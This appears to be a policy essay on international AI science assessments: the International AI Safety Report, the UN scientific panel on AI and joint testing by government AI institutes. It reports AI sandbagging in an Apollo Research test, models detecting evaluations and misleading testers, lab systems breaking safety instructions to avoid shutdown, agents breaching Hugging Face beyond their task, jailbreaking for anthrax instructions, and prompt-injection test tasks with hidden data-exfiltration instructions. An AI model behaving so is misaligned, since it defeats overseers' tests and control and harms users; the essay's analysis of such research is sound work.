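Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, proposed the idea in late October 2023 and won support for it the following week at a summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. He told delegates in a speech that the climate panel had inspired it (UK government, 2023). Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work (UK government, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks*, 2023).

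The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) came out in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul and described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science". The first full report followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. A shorter "key update" in October 2025 covered new capabilities. A second, on safeguards, appeared on 25 November, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). In it, Bengio (2025) warned that it was often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. The second full report came out on 3 February 2026, a few weeks before a summit in New Delhi. No further edition or update appears to have followed by the autumn.

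### Who writes the report and who comments on it

More than 30 people, led by Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads, wrote the 2026 edition. Most work at universities or research institutes, and not all are senior. Tiancheng Hu, for example, who co-wrote the section on current capabilities, is a PhD student at the University of Cambridge. The writers synthesise existing research and do not run experiments for the report. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references.

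According to Bengio and colleagues, outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society organisations and the Expert Advisory Panel. The panel's members, nominated by governments and international organisations, give "technical feedback only". The writers consider all the comments and adopt them "where appropriate", and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report.

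A government that dislikes a sentence can object to it but cannot delete it. Climate delegates deleted the 2014 figures on emissions by income group, whereas Bengio's team could have kept them and noted the objection. The drawback is that governments commit themselves to very little. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so a minister who nominated an adviser can still dispute any part of it.

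The report, like those of the climate panel, does not recommend specific policies. Under its rules, authors should work towards consensus, acknowledge where and why experts differ, and present the debate objectively, according to a summary by the UK government (2024). They can note dissenting views in the text.

Britain's science ministry publishes the report, and nine of the fourteen members of the 2026 secretariat work at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models. The other five are at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. In January 2025 the UK government promised to run the secretariat until countries agreed on "a suitable long-term international home", and a year later it was still doing so. Bengio has credited Britain with accepting that the scientists should have complete independence. This arrangement seems to have worked, but it depends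 on one government's goodwill, whereas the climate panel has written procedures that its member governments adopted together.

Members of the advisory panel can hold senior posts in government or industry, so it is not a panel of independent scientists in the usual sense. In 2025, Britain's member was the chief scientific adviser of the ministry that publishes the report, and Japan's was the chief technology officer of Sony. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* describes members' other role as sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries.

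### The United States leaves the panel

Between the two editions, the panel lost one country.

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who contributed | 96 | over 100 |
| Countries that nominated advisers | 30, including China and the United States | 29, including China |
| International organisations | EU, OECD, UN | EU, OECD, UN |
| Large US-owned developers among the reviewers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft | the same four and OpenAI |
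| Chinese developers among the reviewers | Zhipu | none |

The American member in January 2025 was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. The United States continued to participate after the change of president that month, and the British list of July 2025 names Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department. The October update still listed the number of countries as 30. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists it as 29, so the United States seems to have left in the last few months of work.

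Bengio said that American officials had given feedback on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not answer a request for comment. The decision may have been part of a wider retreat from international bodies, since the United States also left the World Health Organization and the climate panel around the same time. That seems more likely than an objection to the text, because nobody has pointed to a passage that officials disliked, but this is a guess.

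American withdrawal did not delay publication or, as far as outsiders can tell, weaken the text. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon still helped write it. A body that needed every government's consent could have spent months trying to persuade the United States to rejoin. But the country where most frontier developers are based no longer backs the report, which probably matters most when a minister elsewhere wants to cite it to an American counterpart. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the report kept its credibility but lost some legitimacy with one government.

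China stayed involved in the report. Its panel member in 2025 was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers to both editions. No Chinese developer was among the 2026 reviewers, which is a separate and important gap for a report meant to describe frontier AI worldwide.

### Biological weapons: from a trial to a headline

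Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they test parts of the task. In May 2025 Anthropic published a trial in which small groups drafted plans for acquiring such a weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the company's Claude Opus 4 model scored 63%. The scores were for the written plans, and the trial did not test whether anyone could carry them out. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out a dangerous level of help, and released the model with stricter safeguards than it had used before.

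The January 2025 edition came out before this trial and relied on earlier trials. It reported that a model had sometimes written better plans for producing weapons than experts with internet access, and that one company had raised its rating of the risk from low to medium. It added that a real attempt would still take considerable resources and expertise.

In October, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that several leading developers had released their most advanced models with additional safeguards "as a precautionary measure". The February 2026 edition attributes the safeguards to pre-release tests that "could not rule out the possibility" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

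This wording carefully describes what the companies did and why, and it does not present a gap in the evidence as proof of danger. Almost any government could accept it. But the headline sentence omits how much help the models gave and the fact that companies ran or commissioned much of the testing. It also gives no probability, so a minister cannot tell how close the tests came to ruling out the danger.

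"Could not rule out" also depends on how cautious the tester is. Suppose two companies get the same result from the same trial. One demands strong proof of safety and adds safeguards, while the other is satisfied and does nothing. Only the first would appear in a sentence like this, although the two models are equally dangerous. The mackerel advice avoids this problem because ICES gives the chance that the stock will fall below the limit for each possible catch. Such a calculation may not yet be possible for biological risk. The second edition uses forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, but it uses them to describe how AI might develop.

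### Loss of control: from laboratory to incident

The experts disagree much more about loss of control, which the report defines as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report described a broad consensus that current systems could not do this, but experts were divided about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe.

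This only partly follows the rule about disagreement. Readers learn the positions from the summary, but not how many experts hold each one or what evidence would change their minds.

Some of the relevant evidence is about how models behave in tests. Apollo Research, a British group that studies deception by AI systems, published a set of experiments in December 2024. In one, models took an arithmetic test after reading a document warning that developers would remove their arithmetic skills if they scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, got 34% of the answers right after reading this warning, compared with 99% when the document gave it a reason to do well.

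In the October update's summary of this research, Bengio and colleagues wrote that "a small number of studies" had found models that recognised a test and misled the people running it, but that the evidence came mainly from laboratories and the implications for ordinary use were very uncertain. The headline finding in February was firmer: it had become "more common" for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

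The February headline drops the warning about laboratory settings. That is defensible because the headline is about safety tests, which take place in those settings. If a model performs badly on purpose, the test result is wrong whether or not the model would do anything similar in ordinary use. The headline does not support the larger claim that models are escaping human control, and the second edition again judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to do so.

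Five months later, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and they seem to have been looking for answers to the test. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". He was speaking as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, a second post that the United Nations' *Panel Members* confirms.

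The incident weakens the October warning that the evidence came mainly from laboratories, although it did begin in a test, with some safeguards deliberately missing. Whether it also overturns the February judgement depends on the definition of loss of control. People stopped the agents, so control was not lost under the report's definition. The UN panel's definition covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, and the incident comes much closer to meeting it. Governments that read both bodies' work could think the experts had changed their minds about the danger, when part of the change comes from the different definitions.

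### How far governments have taken up the findings

Many governments have received the report. The Australian government's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) summarises the second edition and names its Australian contributors. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* describes a presentation of the report hosted by Daystar University in Kenya.

Ministers have also cited the report, though mostly on occasions connected with it. The French and British ministers for AI and technology wrote a joint foreword to the first edition. For the second, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that it highlighted practical approaches such as testing models and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. His British counterpart, Kanishka Narayan, said it would help governments "take the right decisions today", in the Office of the Chair of the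 International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Praise from a minister at a report's launch barely reaches the second step on the scale of take-up. A better test is whether anyone uses the report to argue for a decision when its authors are not present.

The summits have so far provided little evidence of that. The UK government records that Bengio's team presented the first edition in Paris in February 2025. Most participating countries signed a statement there that praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits but adopted none of the report's findings. The United States and Britain did not sign. A year later, the second edition was due to feature at the summit in New Delhi. A place on the programme shows that governments received the report and wanted people to know about it.

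The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers who sign it to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The 2026 report covers all four, but this overlap does not show that the International AI Safety Report influenced the code, and the dates suggest an older origin. The EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies to follow, already mentioned weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control in the version that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, two months before the interim report.

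The two texts also share some authors. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the January 2025 report, was a vice-chair. Writing the report may have shaped what they proposed for the code, but they might have proposed the same things without it, and it is impossible to tell which from citations alone.

The connection between the report and legislation is easier to follow in California. In June 2025 a working group convened by the governor published advice on frontier AI that cites the International AI Safety Report and its grouping of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. That September the state enacted a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the law's preamble refers to the working group. The connection is still indirect, because the report was only one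 of many sources for the advice that influenced the law.

For governments, the evidence supports the first two steps. Some rules are consistent with the report, but no particular finding has an established path to a binding rule or to compliance with one. Bengio and colleagues note that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

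### Emphasis and choice of authors

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), by Roel Dobbe, criticises the report's first edition for concentrating on technical ways to reduce risk. Dobbe starts from system safety, an engineering tradition that looks for the causes of accidents in organisations, working practices and rules as well as in machines. In that tradition, a system can be unsafe even if its parts are reliable. For example, a medical chatbot that answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly could still be dangerous in a hospital where nobody has time to check its answers.

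The second edition partly addresses this criticism. The first had a part called "Technical approaches to risk management". The second shortens the title to "Risk management" and adds sections on institutional challenges and on building society's resilience. These changes are in the direction Dobbe wanted, and he is among the informal reviewers, but this doesn't prove that the changes were a response to him.

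The 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier. Bengio explains that careful analysis is especially valuable there because uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements the UN panel's work. People who think AI's main harms are already here will find this choice less convincing, since the report now covers only the least certain risks.

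The choice of authors is open to a similar objection. Several writers work for organisations that study severe risks from AI, including Apollo Research and SaferAI, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known people to warn about them. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, he said that AI agents had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human" and called for urgent action. The report itself uses more cautious language, but readers who know the speech may still read the report with it in mind.

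The authors answer that they had full discretion over the content, that the text need not represent the chair's views, and that they disagree among themselves about questions "minor and major". The list of contributors partly supports them. Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could end humanity, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton are both senior advisers. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor, who is in the writing group, argue that AI is a normal technology that will spread slowly. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and dismisses their fears, is not listed in either edition.

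Even a balanced report can be publicized in a one-sided way. According to the 2026 report, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The press release from the chair's office mentions tasks of "multiple hours". The two figures probably reflect different success rates, since the October update had already reported a 50% success rate on some tasks of more than two hours. A journalist working from the press release would get the more impressive figure without learning how often the agents fail.

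### Ageing and company sources

The first edition was already out of date when it was published, because writing ended on 5 December 2024 and OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, later that month. In a note added before publication, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a reasoning test that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the report's risk assessment.

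The authors introduced the key updates to address this problem, and the October one opens by acknowledging that a yearly report cannot keep pace with the field. The updates helped, but the first still took about nine months to appear. Summit dates also determine much of the timetable. The next summit takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). If a third edition waits for it, the gap between full reports will grow to about sixteen months.

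The authors also depend on what others choose to publish, which faster publication would not change. Their mandate is to synthesise scientific literature, and they have no right to ask a company for unpublished test results. They mark sources from AI companies with an asterisk, and 20 of the first 74 sources in the October update have one. Companies publish unflattering research too, at least about limits that do not make their products look dangerous. The 20 sources include a study which found that reasoning models fail above a certain level of complexity, and another which found that models had memorised parts of a well-known programming test.

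Dependence on AI companies for evidence is harder to correct for in cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues attribute their finding that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in attacks to "security analyses by AI companies". Developers can see how customers use their systems and decide which cases to make public, so the published cases may not be typical. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there is not enough data to tell whether attackers or defenders have gained more from AI, as The Standard notes. Developers' logs could help answer that question for attacks that use their systems, but neither the report's writers nor the governments that advise them have a right to see those logs.

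## The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI: universal membership and a three-month first report

Yoshua Bengio also co-chairs the United Nations' assessment of AI. All 193 UN members could vote on who writes it, whereas only 29 countries nominated advisers to the latest International AI Safety Report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. A UN panel's most obvious contribution is to reach those countries.

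### The mandate

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created a panel of 40 experts. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments or employers. They elect one co-chair from a developed country, currently Bengio, and one from a developing country, currently Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

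Under the resolution, the panel must publish an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It can also publish short thematic briefs when it sees a need. Its task is to synthesise existing research, and the resolution gives it no power to demand data from developers.

The panel presents each annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution set up as a meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and civil society. The co-chairs can also brief the General Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year.

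The panel's mandate excludes military AI. A June draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), applied the words "non-military domain" only to the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments had promised a panel. The United Nations draft of 17 July extended the limit to the panel's own activities, and the final text kept it. Even the Secretary-General, António Guterres, seemed to expect the panel to cover more. Asked in February 2026 about the use of AI in Gaza, he told a journalist he hoped the panel would help clarify which technologies exist and how people are using them (United Nations). The panel's first report leaves out military uses and cites the resolution as the reason. The boundary will be hard to keep because armies and criminals can use the same model to find flaws in software.

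### The appointment vote

More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places. The International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Guterres then sent the General Assembly a single list. The resolution allows at most two members with the same nationality or employer. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany.

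The UN General Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States, which had requested the vote, and Paraguay voted against. The other 72 UN members did not vote. The Assembly had adopted the resolution itself six months earlier without a vote.

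The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer quotes her as saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. It reports that the US government also found the selection of members "nontransparent".

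The argument about authority doesn't apply well to the panel, which can only publish reports. The complaint about selection is stronger. The UN had to publish its criteria for applicants, but the Assembly voted on all 40 names together. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Because it couldn't vote on that nominee separately, Ukraine abstained on the whole list.

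### How close governments should be

The vote followed a long argument about independence, which Tony Oweke describes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. His account is first-hand, but he was negotiating for one side, a bloc of 134 developing countries.

The developing countries wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel's administration and governance, and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any way for governments to influence the work. The resolution is closer to the richer countries' position. The Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to governments' nominations, and the Assembly appoints the members, but unlike at the climate panel, governments have no role in reviewing drafts or approving the text.

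Negotiators agreed more readily that technology companies should have no undue influence. Many also distrusted UN agencies, which compete for AI mandates and donors' money. According to Oweke, governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, and did not want to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

That office nonetheless coordinates the panel, and its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, leads the secretariat. Nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN worked on the first report, and three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. They answered to the panel on substance, which gives some protection against UN influence, but UN staff were probably more involved in the report than governments had intended.

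Governments could not agree on rules of procedure like those of the climate panel, so the resolution contains none. In February the British delegate urged the new experts to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they decided. Guterres told them at their first meeting that they would set their working methods within a few months (the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The July report gives the number of meetings but does not explain how the panel settled disagreements.

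### Donors and employers

The resolution provides no new money. It asks the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and invites voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. At the February press conference, a journalist asked how an organisation that expected to run out of money in July could pay for the panel. Guterres replied that he had no doubt about finding funds.

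The report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation created by eBay's founder, as donors "without whom the Panel would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". It does not give the amounts. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a Chinese academic commentary that otherwise welcomes the report, observes that developed countries and a few foundations still pay for many bodies meant to serve the global South. There is no sign that the donors shaped the findings, but the panel could run short of money if one or two of them withdrew.

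Oweke reports that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, some of which have been accused of suppressing unwelcome research by their own staff. Jian Wang, one of the two Chinese members, also has a link to his country's technology industry. He founded Alibaba Cloud, though he now runs a research laboratory.

Candidates had to disclose every financial, professional and personal conflict of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, so outsiders may be unable to check them. Each member has also promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source. But an engineer who owns shares in her employer knows which findings would hurt the company, even if nobody instructs her. Four members cannot outvote the other 36, but they may know things about unpublished systems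 that the others cannot check.

### Three months of work

The panel first met online on 3 March 2026. Over the next three months it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report came out on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue five days later. Its roughly 45 pages cover seven subjects, from the science of AI to farming and child safety.

The report represents "a broad consensus" among the panel's members, and no member has to endorse every point. With 40 authors and three months, a stricter rule might have produced very little. But the report does not record which findings divided the members or how many dissented, even though the panel's stated task includes documenting disagreements among scientists. It also has no confidence scale like the climate panel's to show how likely the experts consider the "catastrophic outcomes" it warns of.

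### What the report finds about frontier AI

The report's main finding is that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. One study measured certain software tasks by how long they take a person, and found that the length of task leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months.

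Testing is also getting harder. Models may have seen the answers during training, and they score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, so the results no longer separate a very good model from a better one. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel warns that models may recognise a test and mislead the testers. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

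The panel is most concerned about AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision. It finds no scientific guarantee that they will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratories, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. There are not yet any reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. These findings mean that nobody can show the systems are safe, but they do not establish that a catastrophe is likely.

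The most concrete evidence is about cybersecurity. During a few weeks of testing in 2026, one model found a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used advanced models to look for weaknesses and fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Much of this evidence comes from Mozilla and from Anthropic, which built the model that found the OpenBSD flaw, so the panel relies on companies here, just as the International AI Safety Report does.

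The panel also lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It reports that studies show AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the actual extent of the risk "remain[s] poorly understood". It does not know whether productivity gains in individual tasks will add up across an economy, and it has little evidence on whether existing ways of governing AI work. The list omits the chance of losing control of AI systems, though nothing elsewhere in the report suggests that the experts can estimate it.

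### The evidence dilemma

The panel takes the idea of an evidence dilemma from the International AI Safety Report, and its own figures show how quickly waiting can become a problem. The length of tasks that AI systems can do more than triples in a year if it doubles every seven months, and grows eightfold if it doubles every four. A minister who waits a year for better evidence will then be deciding about systems that can do tasks three to eight times as long, and some of that evidence will describe the earlier systems.

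The executive summary stresses the danger of waiting. UN News' *‘The science is here’* reports that Guterres went further at the launch and told governments "do not wait". The dilemma alone does not justify that advice, because acting on weak evidence can also do harm. The choice depends on how much harm would follow from acting or waiting by mistake, and how easily a government could undo it. A duty to report serious incidents imposes a fairly small burden, is easy to repeal, and produces evidence on whether stronger rules are necessary. A ban on a whole class of models would do far more harm if the fears behind it proved wrong.

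The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and describes three ways to get evidence sooner. Testers can give systems realistic tasks instead of quizzes. Researchers can study what happens inside a model, for example by training a second program to detect from the model's internal activity whether it is being honest. Companies and governments can keep monitoring systems after release through usage data and incident databases.

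The second and third methods depend heavily on access, which developers control. The dilemma is therefore about who holds the evidence as well as how long it takes to emerge, and companies probably already have some of the evidence governments are waiting for.

### Breadth, haste and the definition of AI

The panel's first report covers seven subjects in 45 pages, so it treats each only briefly, while the latest International AI Safety Report has 220 pages and deals mainly with frontier risks. The panel replies that it did not aim to cover everything and that thematic briefs will go further. Its mandate covers opportunities and impacts as well as risks, and this breadth is part of its appeal to countries that build no frontier systems. For a health ministry in Eritrea, the most useful passage may be one that a report on frontier risks would probably have left out, about a machine translation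 error in Tigrinya that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

The report's haste shows in small errors. According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the main text puts roughly 60% of American employment in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The report describes the rise in Firefox bug fixes as 1,000%, but its own figures give an increase of at least 1,300%. These errors do not affect the main findings, but outside reviewers might have caught them, and the report mentions no outside review. The panel calls the report preliminary and writes that any snapshot of such a fast-moving field "requires a commitment to revision". The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

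Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". He compares it with earlier official definitions and finds that the people who build the systems have gradually disappeared:

| Definition | Objectives | Mentions design |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | No |
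| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | Yes |
| UN panel, 2026 | not mentioned | No |

Salvaggio fears that because the definition leaves out people, the policies governments base on it will too. He links the wording to Bengio's concern about systems that behave in ways their designers did not expect, and argues that such warnings also advertise the products.

The rest of the report answers Salvaggio's criticism fairly well. It points out that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and it identifies design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm, in a sentence Salvaggio himself calls sensible. A definition also need not settle who is responsible. The definition in the EU's law doesn't mention developers either, but the law requires companies that provide high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Salvaggio's criticism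 still applies if a legislator copies only the panel's definition, and the panel could easily have added a few words about designers and their objectives.

### Politics and government ownership

The panel claims a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate", but McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that it can answer its questions without making political judgements. He argues that how a country should attract investment or build computing capacity is a political matter, as is the choice of what counts as an opportunity. He also sees a contradiction between the report's warning that a few firms hold too much power over AI and its support for spreading AI quickly to poorer countries, which would need those firms' money and equipment.

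The panel recognises part of this problem, noting that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI but lose practical control over it. It suggests open models and coalitions of countries that pool their resources, but pooling still requires chips and capital that few countries have.

The report also goes beyond describing options and recommends some. It states that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. These recommendations may well be right, but a UN panel recommending a UN platform makes the American complaint of overreach easier to defend.

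Oweke raises a different political problem, that scientists completely isolated from governments may produce findings no government uses. The panel's report carries much the same disclaimer as the International AI Safety Report, so a government can vote for the panel and dismiss its findings a few months later without contradicting itself.

The panel offers to take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and "to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This could let governments choose some of the questions while the experts kept control of the answers, which is close to the light link that developing countries had asked for. For now it is only an offer, because the resolution has no procedure for governments to set tasks.

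### From Geneva to New York

The panel was due to present the report to governments at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the UN expected more than 30 of the 40 members to attend. The meeting had no power to turn findings into rules. The resolution provides for only one written product from the Dialogue, a summary by its two co-chairs, who in 2026 came from El Salvador and Estonia. Presentation at the Dialogue counts as the first step on the scale of take-up. Guterres cited the report when he urged governments to act, but this is weak evidence of the second step because he had helped to create the panel.

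Governments had already said in February what they wanted from the panel. China asked it to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called for international frameworks that include developing countries fairly. The EU and its partners put scientific excellence and independence first. Only the United States rejected the panel's mandate outright in the debate.

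The July report covers something of interest to most of them. A delegate can quote the pages on languages and computing power and ignore those on loss of control. Wide support for the panel is therefore poor evidence that governments agree about frontier risk. Officials can even use the same idea to support opposite positions. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, Guterres welcomed the report in July by saying, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." In September Kratsios used almost the same sentence at the Security Council to argue against global regulation.

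Two days before that meeting, on 21 September, the panel published its first thematic brief, on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents about two months earlier. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises two lessons. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The second, which the panel thinks is graver, is the possibility that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

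Two months is quick for an international assessment, and the timing put the brief in front of world leaders gathering in New York. But the speed made the brief somewhat less credible. Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one in an "advance unedited version". Its press release concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a lot to infer from one incident, even though the brief also draws on wider research.

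The panel's next annual report is due at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. That meeting's co-chairs must hold talks between governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI, so the panel's findings could enter an agreed but non-binding UN text. The results feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Governments can also decide then whether to continue the panel's mandate, more than a year before its first members finish their terms in February 2029.

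## Joint testing by government AI institutes: who gathers the evidence

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel both rely on what others publish, whereas fisheries scientists also collect their own data at sea. The mackerel egg survey goes ahead whatever the industry thinks of the results, and ICES can use it to check the fleets' own records, which were very misleading about northern cod. The closest equivalent for frontier AI is a government institute that tests AI systems.

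Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest government AI institutes, has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The British sum probably covers several years. The British institute's staff try to get chatbots to help with dangerous tasks. In one case, they sent thousands of automated prompts until a system explained how to make anthrax. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested.

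### A network of ten, without China

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement (2024) described the institutes as technical organisations that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI. Like the advisory bodies, the network has no power over anyone.

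In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to a renewed focus on measurement. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names that year, so politics probably played a part.

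The network still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026. China is not among them, although The Indian Express lists it among countries with similar institutes. The United States is less involved than its membership suggests, since the accounts of the two most recent joint tests do not name it as a participant. Germany may join later. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute, but *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) notes that the government has yet to settle the institute's mandate or what should happen when its researchers find a serious risk.

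### What the joint tests measured

The network has run three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a trial run on a single model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls it a "proof-of-concept". Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second in February 2025. It aimed to find out whether results change with the language of the test and whether AI can grade answers as well as people can (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

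The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. One half, led by Singapore, covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, from English and French to Telugu and Kiswahili, along with simulated tools for jobs such as reading files or sending money. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's data to a stranger. Two other models then graded each agent's actions, and people who knew the language graded them separately.

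The larger model passed about 46% of its tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These figures are hard to interpret because an agent that used its tools poorly could score as badly as a dangerous one. In some of the harmless tasks, an agent also failed if it refused to help or could not use the tools, and in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of harmless tasks.

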